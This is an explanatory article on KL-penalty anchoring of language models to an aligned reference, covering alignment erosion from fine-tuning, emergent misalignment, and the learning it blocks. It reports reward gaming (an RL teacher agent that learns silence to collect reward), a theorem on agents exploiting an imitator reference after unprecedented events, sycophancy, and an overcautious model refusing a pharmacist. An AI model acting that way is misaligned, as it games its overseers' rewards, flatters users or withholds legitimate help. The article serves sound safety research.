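# Anchoring a language model to its aligned reference: what it costs in learning and what it leaves uncorrected

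## What it means to anchor a model to an aligned reference

A large language model generates text using a neural network, and its output for a given prompt depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers train a model until it behaves acceptably, test it and release it. Usually they then keep training it, which can damage the behaviour they tested for. One safeguard is to keep a frozen copy of the tested model, called the aligned reference, and use an anchor to keep the new version close to it. An anchor is any term or constraint in training that penalises departure from the reference.

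To compare how two versions of a model behave, a developer needs to describe their behaviour in numbers. For any prompt, a model assigns a probability to every possible response, and researchers call a model described by these probabilities a policy. Two versions can have different weights but almost the same policy.

### From base model to aligned reference

A model starts as a base model, which developers train only to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares a base model's response with that of a model trained further. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about an Arizona senator, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the research institute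 Ai2 made by training that base model further, gave only the name and the dates in office.

This further training is called post-training, and most of it takes one of two forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies example responses, and each update raises the probability the model assigns to them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a scoring system gives each a reward, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward may come from a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, or from a program that checks a mathematical answer. Lambert estimates that Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and ten thousand RL prompts, and writes that leading models now go through many rounds. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, a company account from May 2025, describes SFT on responses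 by humans or existing models, followed by RL with rewards from several sources.

The trained model becomes an aligned reference once its developer has tested it and found its behaviour acceptable, so the label is only as reliable as those tests.

Developers update an aligned model because facts change and users want skills it lacks. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) add another reason, which is to correct errors and biases discovered after training. They note that training on the new data alone doesn't work because the network adapts too strongly to it, so companies often retrain from scratch, which is expensive. Some improvements need no change to the weights. Retrieval software can fetch documents at the time of use and place them in the prompt. Context-based learning can also improve answers through changes to prompts, examples,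 notes or memory files. Still, developers often change the weights. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, each with new post-training.

One of those updates, in April 2025, made OpenAI's model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company's own specification included the instruction "don't be sycophantic", as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out, but OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy before release. It then withdrew the update. Willison (2025) called the episode "an AI personality bug". An anchor to the previous version would probably have penalized at least some of that change. If OpenAI had instead used the sycophantic version as the reference for its next round of training, the same kind of penalty would have made the fault harder to correct.

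### KL divergence, with an example

The usual measure of how far one policy is from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write P(y) for the probability that the new model gives to a response y, and R(y) for the probability that the reference gives to it. Then

KL(P ‖ R) = the sum, over all responses y, of P(y) × ln( P(y) / R(y) ).

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and R generally gives a different number. KL(P ‖ R) is called reverse KL and averages over the new model's responses. KL(R ‖ P) is called forward KL and averages over the reference's responses.

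Suppose a pharmacist asks for the largest safe dose of a common painkiller, and a model can only answer or decline. The reference model is overcautious and declines with probability 0.9 and answers with probability 0.1. After further training, the new model does each with probability 0.5.

Reverse KL: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

Forward KL: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

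The gap between reverse and forward KL widens at extreme probabilities. If the reference had answered only one time in a hundred, the same new model would have a reverse KL of 1.61 nats and a forward KL of 0.64. Reverse KL penalizes new behaviour most heavily, because it grows without limit as the reference's probability for something the new model does approaches zero. Forward KL grows without limit when the new model all but stops doing something the reference did often, so it most heavily penalizes dropping old behaviour. Most RL training of language models uses reverse KL, according to Lambert.

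A real prompt has too many possible responses to sum over, so the training software samples responses from the new model, computes the probability of each under both models, and averages the difference between the log probabilities.

### The anchored objective

In SFT the quantity to minimise, without an anchor, is the loss −ln P(y\*|x), where x is a prompt and y\* the example response. It is small when the model gives the example a high probability. The anchored version adds the penalty:

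minimise the average of [ −ln P(y\*|x) + β × KL(P ‖ R) ].

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained with this objective in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* and computed the KL term on the new task's prompts. Because the frozen copy also has to process every example, this takes about one and a half times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

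In RL the aim is to maximise a reward r(x, y), so the penalty comes off:

maximise the average of [ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(P ‖ R).

The number β is the anchor strength. In RL, the second objective has an exact solution, derived by Lambert, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to R(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ). In the pharmacist example, if an answer earns a reward of 1 and a refusal 0, training to the optimum multiplies the reference's 1 to 9 odds of answering by exp(1/β). With β at 5, the model answers 12% of the time, up from 10%. At 1 it answers 23% of the time, and at 0.2 it answers 94% of the time. The formula depends on the reward only through its ratio to β, so a value of β means little without knowing the scale of the rewards.

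Lambert presents the KL penalty chiefly as a defence against over-optimisation, and guarding safe behaviour was not the main reason it entered RL. Rewards are imperfect stand-ins for what developers want, and a model optimised too hard for them can drift into repeated text, sudden changes of language or fluent reasoning with wildly wrong answers. To prevent this, the reference need only be a sensible starting point. Using the same penalty to preserve alignment requires more of the reference, because the reference's behaviour becomes the standard.

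### Four choices that fix an anchor

A developer has to decide what to compare, on which inputs, how strongly to penalise a difference, and whether the reference may ever change.

The KL penalty compares outputs. Another method penalises changes to the weights themselves, in proportion to each weight's estimated importance for earlier tasks. In the common form, which van de Ven and colleagues set out, the penalty for a single weight is half its importance times the square of its change. Changing a weight of importance 100 by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the penalty, while the same change to a weight of importance 1 adds 0.005. Importance is hard to estimate because the relation between a network's weights and its behaviour is so complicated. The two approaches overlap. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) observes that a penalty on outputs indirectly restrains the weights that most affect them, and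 Riemer and colleagues show that, for small changes, the KL penalty approximates a weighted squared distance between the old and new weights.

The remaining possibility is to compare internal activations, the numbers that the network computes between prompt and response. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this with a few dangerous requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions. For each request, the method records the frozen model's last internal state, just before the network turns that state into words, and penalises the new model for the squared difference between its own state and the recorded one.

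That method applies its anchor to dangerous requests that are separate from the new task's data. Riemer and colleagues instead compare the two models on the new task's own prompts, as does an older technique called learning without forgetting. According to van de Ven and colleagues, that technique tends to work when old and new inputs resemble each other, but carries no guarantee when they do not. An anchor on the new task's prompts penalises change where the developer wants it, as with the pharmacist's question. Separate prompts avoid this conflict but protect only the behaviour they represent.

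Riemer and colleagues say that a strong anchor (high β) prevents learning as well as forgetting, while a weak one allows both. They also report intermediate values of β at which their models kept general knowledge and still learned the new tasks.

Lambert writes that the reference is most often the model after SFT, though it can be an earlier checkpoint (a saved version) from RL. Many methods in the wider field replace the reference after every task with the current network. Each replacement resets the penalty to zero, so the model can move further from the first reference each round while the penalty covers only the distance moved in that round.

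### Stability, plasticity and what can go wrong with each

Stability means keeping existing behaviour and abilities while a model trains on something else. Plasticity is the capacity to acquire new knowledge, skills or behaviour from that training. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) explains that a network with too much plasticity constantly loses what it had stored, while one with too much stability cannot store anything new efficiently. The dilemma's name comes from Stephen Grossberg, a theorist of brain and neural networks, and van de Ven and colleagues cite his 1982 work for it. *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* (Grossberg, 2020) describes the requirement as fast learning without catastrophic forgetting over the lifetime of a human or machine.

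Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed that even a little training on new data wiped out much of what simple networks had learned. Some researchers in the 1980s had hoped that forgetting would be mild, because the many small changes to the weights might mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. The networks had enough capacity for both tasks, since the same network can learn both if the training mixes them.

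An average score across tasks hides whether a model has kept old skills or learned new ones. A network that scores 0% on the old task and 100% on the new one has the same average as a network with the scores reversed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, therefore measure stability as the change in the score on each earlier task since the model learned it, and plasticity as the gain on a task from training on it. They also found that a model can retain information it fails to use. A model's final outputs often suggested that it had badly forgotten an earlier classification task, but a new classifier trained on its internal features could recover nearly all of the lost performance.

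Forgetting, in the strict sense, is the loss of an ability because of training on something else. Alignment erosion is the loss of safe or intended behaviour during later training, even on harmless data, and it can happen without any loss of ability. When Lu and colleagues ran ordinary SFT on data that was one-tenth harmful, the model did well on the ordinary tasks in the mix but its refusals largely collapsed, so task scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

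Failure to learn also has two causes that are easy to confuse. The first is that the network itself loses plasticity. In the older networks that Mermillod and colleagues discuss, early training pushes units towards the flat ends of their response curve, where even a large error produces almost no adjustment, and the first patterns become entrenched. Adding a small constant to the slope removed the effect in their simulations. The second cause is the anchor. The network could still change, but the objective penalizes the change too heavily. Repeating the training with β at zero distinguishes the two causes. If the learning returns, the anchor was the obstacle.

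Riemer and colleagues interpret the KL penalty as a prior belief that the reference is the model most likely to be correct, and that alternatives become exponentially less likely as their outputs diverge from it. This belief is sensible for a well-tested refusal to explain how to build a bomb, but not for a fact that has changed since the reference was trained, or for a refusal to answer a pharmacist's legitimate question. An anchor strong enough to protect the bomb refusal may therefore also block the knowledge and skills that the new training was meant to add, and may preserve the reference's mistakes along with its good behaviour.

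## What an anchor protects, and what distance from the reference fails to measure

The safety argument for anchoring is that the aligned reference passed its tests, so a model kept close to it should also behave acceptably. But any training that teaches the model something moves its policy, so the argument also depends on the premise that a small distance from the reference means a small loss of alignment.

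### Harmless data can erode safe behaviour

The worry behind anchoring is well founded. In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can compromise an aligned model's safety even when the people doing it intend no such thing. Harmless training responses caused some of the damage, according to the summary by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured the effect of fine-tuning on harmless data in newer models. They fine-tuned each of three aligned models on four ordinary datasets in turn, covering general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from the AdvBench test set. Before fine-tuning, the rate was about 2% for Qwen2.5 and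 3% for Llama 3.1. The table gives the average rate over the four stages and three repeated runs.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty towards the aligned model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Penalty on changes to important weights | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Training only on selected examples | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

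The KL penalty made almost no difference. On HarmBench, a more varied set of attacks, 27.8% of attacks on Llama 3.1 succeeded after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.7% with the penalty. The penalty may have been too weak to test anchoring fairly. Models trained with it scored about as well on the new tasks as models trained without it, or slightly better, as we would expect if it barely restrained them. The rates also vary widely from stage to stage, so the three-point improvement on Qwen2.5 is weak evidence that the penalty helps.

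Researchers have proposed several reasons why harmless data does this. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, a 2026 paper on safety loss in fine-tuning, lists two: alignment training mostly affects the first few words of a response, and a model tends to fall back towards its pre-trained behaviour because there is far more pre-training data than alignment data. Bach and colleagues suspected that some examples cause more of this fallback than others. They ranked the examples in one harmless dataset by gradient, which measures how strongly an example pushes on the weights. They then trained separate models on a high-gradient fifth, a random fifth and a fifth from the middle of the range.

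They also measured each model's KL divergence from the aligned model. For Qwen2.5, the high-gradient model had a KL of 0.25, and 18.4% of attacks on it succeeded. The figures were 0.23 and 12.7% for the random selection, and 0.17 and 5.8% for the middle selection. The order was the same for Llama 3.1, with 0.14 and 15.1% for high-gradient, 0.11 and 9.8% for random, and 0.06 and 4.9% for middle.

Within each model, more distance from the reference went with more harm, which supports the premise. But KL distance is much less useful for setting a limit. Llama at a KL of 0.14 was far less safe than Qwen2.5 at 0.17, so a threshold that works for one model could fail on another. And on Qwen2.5, successful attacks rose by nearly half as KL rose from 0.23 to 0.25.

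### How well distance predicts forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give the best-known evidence that distance matters. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Some runs used SFT and others used RL without a KL penalty. At similar scores on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all their earlier performance, while the SFT models lost much of it.

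To find out why, the researchers needed many complete training runs, which are expensive with language models, so they built a miniature version of the experiment. They trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, then trained it further on a task that accepted any label with the same parity (even or odd) as the digit shown. Many different policies solve that task perfectly. The researchers measured forgetting as the drop in the network's accuracy on clothing.

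A curve fitted to forward KL from the original network, measured only on the new digit task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). For reverse KL, the R² was 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved had R² values between 0.34 and 0.58, and changes in internal activations did about as poorly. In the language-model runs, the R² for KL was lower, at 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates.

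Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the idea by intervention, which is more persuasive than a good fit. In the digit task, they could calculate the set of correct labels closest in KL to the original network. SFT on those labels forgot even less than RL did. On this account, RL preserves old skills only because it trains on responses the model already tends to give, which keeps the model close to the original. This is convenient for developers, who can measure KL on the new task without keeping any data from the old ones. They say they cannot explain the mechanism and do not know whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

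*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and RL on Llama and Qwen models and also found that RL forgets less, but it found a weaker link between forgetting and KL. Across its models, methods and tasks, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52, which must be squared, giving 0.27, to be comparable to the R² from Shenfeld and colleagues. The comparison is rough because Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve and a correlation assumes a straight line, but the gap is large.

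Individual runs show that a model can move further from its reference and lose less on other tests. A Qwen model trained on its own earlier correct answers to general-knowledge questions moved 3.0 nats and lost 14.0 points on other tests. The same model trained instead on a larger model's answers moved 9.2 nats and lost 11.9 points. A Llama model trained by RL on arithmetic puzzles moved 70.6 nats and lost nothing. Part of the 70.6 nats may reflect response length, because KL accumulates over every word of a response, but a developer who watched the raw number would have stopped a harmless run.

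Chen and colleagues also switched off the KL penalty in their RL runs. This hardly changed the balance between learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Retention seems to come mainly from training on the model's own current responses. When such training also includes an anchor, retention attributed to the anchor may come from the choice of data.

Neither correlation measures how well KL predicts a loss of alignment. Shenfeld and colleagues tested their language models on common sense, general knowledge, coding, instruction following and whether they repeat popular falsehoods, but not on whether they still refuse dangerous requests. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests but averaged them with tests of ability. With five tests in the average, a drop of 10 points could mean 10 points lost on each test, or 50 points lost on a single safety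 test and none on the others. The measures may also rank differently as predictors of lost safety. Weight changes predicted forgetting poorly in the miniature network, but Bach and colleagues found that a penalty on weight changes protected Qwen2.5 much better than the KL penalty did.

### A small average can hide a harmful change

Distance from the reference can also stay small when a model becomes more harmful, because the distance is averaged over prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a dangerous request. The reference complies with it with probability 0.001, and after further training the new model always complies. The reverse KL on that prompt is 1 × ln(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats. If nothing has changed on the other 9,999 prompts, the average is 6.9/10,000, or about 0.0007 nats.

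Forward KL does not solve the problem. It is infinite if the new model never refuses, but if the model refuses even one time in a thousand, it is only 6.9 nats on that prompt and 0.0007 nats averaged over all prompts. A developer who estimates the average from 1,000 random prompts will probably miss the change, since there is a 90% chance that none of them is such a request.

Now suppose the reference opens one answer in ten with a one-line summary, and new training makes the model do so every time. The distance from the reference is then ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats, on every prompt. The average distance is more than 3,000 times that of the dangerous change, though a user might not notice the extra summaries.

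An average is therefore a poor measure of safety, but averaging is less of a problem for a KL penalty during training. If the dangerous request is among the training prompts, averaging divides its reward and its penalty by the same 10,000, so its rarity does not change which is larger. At an anchor strength of 0.05, the value Chen and colleagues used, full compliance would incur a penalty of 0.05 × 6.9, or about 0.35 units of reward. A faulty reward of 1 for complying would easily outweigh that, but without such a reward the penalty would push the model back towards refusal. The penalty does not apply to a request missing from the training prompts.

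Format changes are not necessarily safe. In experiments by Bach and colleagues, the high-gradient examples that did the most damage were largely short-answer tasks, where the target was only a few words but the aligned model would have written at length. Learning to answer briefly is harmless in itself, but those models also refused less. A large KL caused by a new format may therefore be a false alarm or a sign of real erosion, and we can't tell which from the KL alone.

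### When the reference only imitates trusted people

All this assumes that the reference is a good standard. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) questions that assumption for a reference that has learned to predict what trusted people would do. Such a model only estimates their behavior, and a capable agent may be able to exploit its errors.

Closeness in KL does not carry over from one pair of policies to another. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, while the imitator and the new agent each take it one time in 200. The agent's KL from the imitator is zero, and the people's KL from the imitator is 0.005 nats. But the agent's KL from the people is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

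The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the trusted people behave. The imitator halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length, then adjusts the weights according to how well each program predicts what the people have done so far.

For any program that fits this record, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, then switches to behaviour that earns nearly the most reward possible. Because the event has never happened, both programs fit the record equally well, and the imitator cannot use the record to rule out the longer one. If the switch takes D extra bits to write, programs of this kind keep at least 2^−D of the total weight.

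An RL agent can wait for the event and then adopt the switched behaviour. The total KL divergence is at most D × ln 2 nats, or about 14 nats when D is 20 bits, however long the agent keeps acting afterwards. Collecting more data on the trusted people also helps little. It makes the simplest event that has not yet happened harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows extraordinarily slowly.

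The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The reward is imperfect enough that earning nearly the maximum is bad.
- The agent is capable enough to find the strategies that earn it.
- The reward and the unprecedented event are both simple to describe.
- The imitator resembles the ideal one, which no real computer could run.

Even then, the theorem shows only that a dangerous policy exists within a certain KL budget. A tight enough budget would exclude that policy, but it would probably also exclude much of what the developer wanted from RL.

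To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student. The language model Mixtral supplied the student's lines and also served as the reference. The agent earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive in tone, and had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so mutual silence was a reliable source of reward. The first few silences used much of the agent's budget, but after them Mixtral predicted further silence, so continuing used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent less consistently. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85%.

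A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps saying nothing in even that share of real conversations. The agent had probably moved further from real people than from the model of them. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the average KL per word was lower. Averaging over words can hide a change, just as averaging over prompts can.

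The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem relies on behaviour being simple because it earns high reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment also produced nothing worse than a useless teacher. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say that current models are too weak to show the full predicted failure.

An aligned reference may be more than an imitator, because its developer has tested it and may have used RL to suppress bad behaviour. This helps in situations the developer thought to test, but less in unprecedented ones, which the theorem is about. Even a tested reference, if it was made by SFT, has learned by imitating examples.

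Cohen and colleagues don't recommend abandoning KL either. They show that limiting total variation distance, another common measure of the gap between two policies, would be worse, because the only actions to become more likely would be those that maximise the faulty reward. KL at least guarantees that anything impossible under the reference stays impossible. They propose changing the reference to a cautious imitator of trusted people. For each action, the imitator would use the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about those people assigns to it, and it would use the remaining probability to ask for help. Staying close to this imitator would, with high probability, be at least as strict as staying close to the people themselves. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and an agent anchored to one would sometimes have to stop and wait for a human.

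### When later training drops the penalty

A KL penalty restrains a model only while it is part of the training objective, and whoever fine-tunes the model next may leave it out. Research on emergent misalignment gives some idea of the risk. It shows that a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can give misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that training reaches this broad misalignment much more easily than misalignment confined to the narrow task. Zhang and colleagues, who summarise the result, add some evidence by fine-tuning a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several schedules for the size of each update. They hoped that one schedule would teach the model the advice without the broader damage, but none did noticeably better on broad alignment for the same success on the training data.

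If the broad solution is the easier one, a KL penalty that confines the bad behaviour to financial advice keeps the model at a solution that training without the penalty would tend to move it away from. A little more training on the same data without the penalty might then bring the broad misalignment back. A model that passes its safety tests at the end of anchored training could therefore be less secure than its scores indicate, and the KL at that point would not show this.

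We don't yet know how durable any of these changes are. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that effect came from differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the usual tests for misalignment can also mistake lost ability for it. They tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour could misbehave in very different ways. To know whether an anchor has worked, a developer needs to test for the particular behaviours it was meant to preserve.

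## Whether strong anchoring blocks new skills and knowledge

Anchoring would cost nothing if every useful update left the model close to its reference. The argument that a strong anchor blocks learning has three premises:

- Useful updates need behaviour that is rare in the reference.
- The anchor penalises that behaviour, and the penalty grows as the behaviour gets rarer.
- A β high enough to protect alignment is also high enough for the penalty to outweigh the benefit of the update.

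The claim about the penalty is mathematical, so we can check it exactly for a simple task.

### What a rare answer costs

Suppose a program marks each response and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Write q for the probability that the reference answers correctly, and p for the probability that the new model does. There may be thousands of right responses and thousands of wrong ones, but the best anchored policy keeps the reference's proportions within each group, because changing them would add to the penalty and earn nothing. That leaves only p to choose. With reverse KL, training aims to maximise

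p − β × [ p × ln(p/q) + (1−p) × ln( (1−p)/(1−q) ) ].

The slope of this expression is zero when

ln( p/(1−p) ) = ln( q/(1−q) ) + 1/β.

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and σ is the function that turns a logit back into a probability. The solution is therefore p = σ(logit q + 1/β). This is the rule from the pharmacist example, in which training multiplies the odds by exp(1/β). When β is 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000. That raises a model's accuracy from 5% to 99.9%, but a model that is correct one time in a million reaches only about 2%.

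With forward KL, the quantity to maximise is

p − β × [ q × ln(q/p) + (1−q) × ln( (1−q)/(1−p) ) ].

Setting the slope to zero gives p² − (1−β)p − βq = 0, and the solution is

p = ½ × [ 1 − β + √( (1−β)² + 4βq ) ].

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents both solutions as a theorem. The table shows how often the new model answers correctly under each.

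| β | Reverse KL, from 5% | Reverse KL, from one in a million | Forward KL, from 5% | Forward KL, from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 95.3% | 95.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 2.2% | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 28.0% | 0.0007% | 54.6% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.0003% | 22.4% | 0.1% |

Forward and reverse KL differ because they average over different responses. Under reverse KL, a model that always answers correctly is ln(1/q) nats from the reference, where q is the reference's probability of answering correctly. That is 3.0 nats if q is 5% and 13.8 nats if q is one in a million. With a β of 0.1, the penalties are 0.30 and 1.38, compared with a maximum reward of 1.

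Forward KL averages over the reference's own responses. If hardly any of those are correct, the exact rarity of correct answers hardly affects the penalty. The penalty comes from making the old wrong answers less likely, and is roughly ln(1/(1−p)), where p is the trained model's probability of answering correctly. Going from 90% to 99% correct adds 2.3 nats. At a β of 0.1, that adds 0.23 to the penalty but only 0.09 to the reward, so the model stops at about 90%. The premise that anchors penalise rare behaviour therefore holds for reverse KL but mostly not for forward KL, which can still block learning by penalising the loss of old behaviour.

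Even under reverse KL, the penalty rises slowly with rarity. The model reaches 50% correct when β equals 1/ln((1−q)/q). That threshold is 0.34 when q is 5%, 0.072 when q is one in a million, and 0.036 when q is one in a trillion, so halving β from 0.072 offsets a further millionfold drop in q.

An RL run would rarely get far enough for this to matter, because it learns only from the successes it samples. A model that is correct one time in a million and writes 16 responses per round needs 62,500 rounds, on average, to produce its first success. Setting β to zero would not reduce that number, so the anchor is not the obstacle.

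### Where the formulas stop applying

The formulas assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the KL is computed over whole responses, and that the task and the anchor use the same prompts. They describe the best possible policy, which a real network may not reach in the training time available. If the anchor uses different prompts, new behaviour adds no KL penalty unless it also changes the model's responses to those prompts. GRPO, the algorithm used in all the RL experiments below, divides each reward by the spread of rewards among responses to the same prompt, so its β does not have the same meaning as the β in the formulas.

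SFT needs a separate calculation. The developer supplies the right answer, so the model doesn't have to find it, and the loss −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero. For a single word that the reference gives probability q, the best anchored p under reverse KL satisfies

p × ( logit p − logit q ) = 1/β.

When β is 0.1, anchored SFT raises the probability of a one-in-a-million word to about 69%, compared with 2% in RL. Under forward KL, it rises to about 91%. Anchored SFT should therefore learn rare answers far better than anchored RL does, at least when the answer is short. If an answer needed ten such words in a row, and the reference gave each a one-in-a-million probability given the words before it, the chance of producing them all at 69% each would be about 2%.

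### A test of protection and learning together

Testing whether protecting alignment takes a β high enough to block learning requires an experiment that measures both alignment and learning. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) ran one in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, where they looked for safeguards against emergent misalignment that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models.

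They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already aligned model, on four datasets of subtly bad answers: insecure code, and harmful advice on law, medicine and security. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged the results. It scored answers to 24 general questions for broad misalignment, and answers to 30 held-out questions from each dataset to see whether the model had learned the narrow task. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored low on alignment but still made sense. The KL penalty applied to the training prompts. These are the averages over the four datasets, with one run for each setting:

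| β | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained field |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

On average, no setting preserved nearly all of the learning while removing nearly all of the broad misalignment. At 0.03, the model learned nearly everything in the training data but kept more than half of the broad misalignment. Raising the setting to 0.1 removed almost all of the broad misalignment but also nearly half of the learning.

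The averages don't show how much the trade-off varied between datasets. With insecure code, a β of 0.03 cut broad misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5%, and the model still wrote insecure code about as often (50.2% against 51.6%). With legal advice, the same β only reduced broad misalignment from 25.3% to 18.4%. A developer could not have predicted from β alone that the trade-off would be mild for insecure code and severe for legal advice.

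Lost learning is also hard to interpret when the task is harmful. Few developers would object if the anchor kept a model from learning to give dangerous medical advice, so Kaczér and colleagues added two harmless tasks.

One task is OpSwap, an arithmetic exercise in which the symbols change meaning. In its easiest altered version, plus and times swap meanings, so "4 + 2" equals 8. Harder versions also swap minus and division, or rotate all four symbols. The other task is answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The table compares the KL penalty with three other safeguards. Its arithmetic column averages the three altered versions.

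| Safeguard | Broad misalignment | Narrow task learned | Altered arithmetic | Faroese questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% | 0.3% | 44.6% |
| Penalty on internal activations | 18.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% | 39.5% |
| SafeLoRA | 10.8% | 20.5% | 31.8% | 43.8% |
| Adding 5% safe examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 34.4% | 43.9% |

SafeLoRA is applied after training. It compares the new update with the direction in which the original alignment training moved the weights, and projects the parts that deviate too far back onto that direction. The penalty on activations barely helped alignment at any strength the researchers tried.

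The model trained with the KL penalty scored exactly the same on altered arithmetic as it had before training. This is the clearest case of an anchor blocking a harmless skill, and it happened at the β the researchers chose because it protected against misalignment. On ordinary arithmetic, where the symbols keep their usual meaning, the anchored model scored 48.2% and the unanchored one 37.0%.

The complete failure on altered arithmetic is still puzzling. By the SFT calculation above, a β of 0.1 should allow even a word that starts at one-in-a-million probability to become the model's most likely choice. A solution needs several surprising words, which would lower the score, but probably not to zero in every version. Training made only one pass through the data, so the anchor may have slowed the learning without making it impossible. Kaczér and colleagues tried one β on this task, in single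 runs, so we don't know whether a β of 0.03 or longer training would have worked.

On the Faroese task, by contrast, the untrained model scored zero, yet the anchored model learned at least as well as the unanchored one. This is probably because the answers are in the passages. A model that puts a correct answer inside a full sentence can score zero on exact match, and learning to give only the answer is a small change. A reference model's score of zero therefore does not show that it rarely produces the necessary behaviour.

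The safe examples come from a general collection of harmless requests and good answers. Mixing them into training protected alignment nearly as well as the KL penalty and did not measurably reduce learning. This counts against the strongest version of the argument, that protecting alignment inevitably blocks new skills. But after training on bad security advice with the safe examples mixed in, 26% of the model's general answers were incoherent, compared with 19% with no safeguard and 2% with the KL penalty.

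A later version of the study reduced this problem by selecting the safe examples more carefully and removing refusals. With 5% of these examples, broad misalignment averaged 1.0%, the model learned the narrow task fully, and fewer answers were incoherent than with no safeguard. The advantage was less clear on the larger Qwen2.5-32B. The selected examples cut broad misalignment from 30.3% to 4.5%, while the KL penalty cut it to 2.8% but prevented more than half of the narrow learning.

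The later version also tested two methods meant to keep the model from learning a bad character. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt describes the model as an evil assistant, so that training puts less pressure on it to become one by default. On the 32B model, this reduced broad misalignment to 4.5% and preserved about 71% of the narrow learning. The other method adds a direction associated with evil to the model's internal activations during training, for much the same reason. On the 7B model, it reduced broad misalignment to 0.8% but preserved only 64% of the narrow learning. This second method also improved the Faroese score to 48.9%, and the researchers cannot fully explain why.

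### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Kaczér and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by RL on school mathematics. It answered 66% of the test questions correctly before training and 91% after training without a penalty. Accuracy after training fell as the penalty grew stronger, to 88% with β at 0.1, 78% at 0.3 and 61% at 1. These are averages over three runs, each tested on 100 questions.

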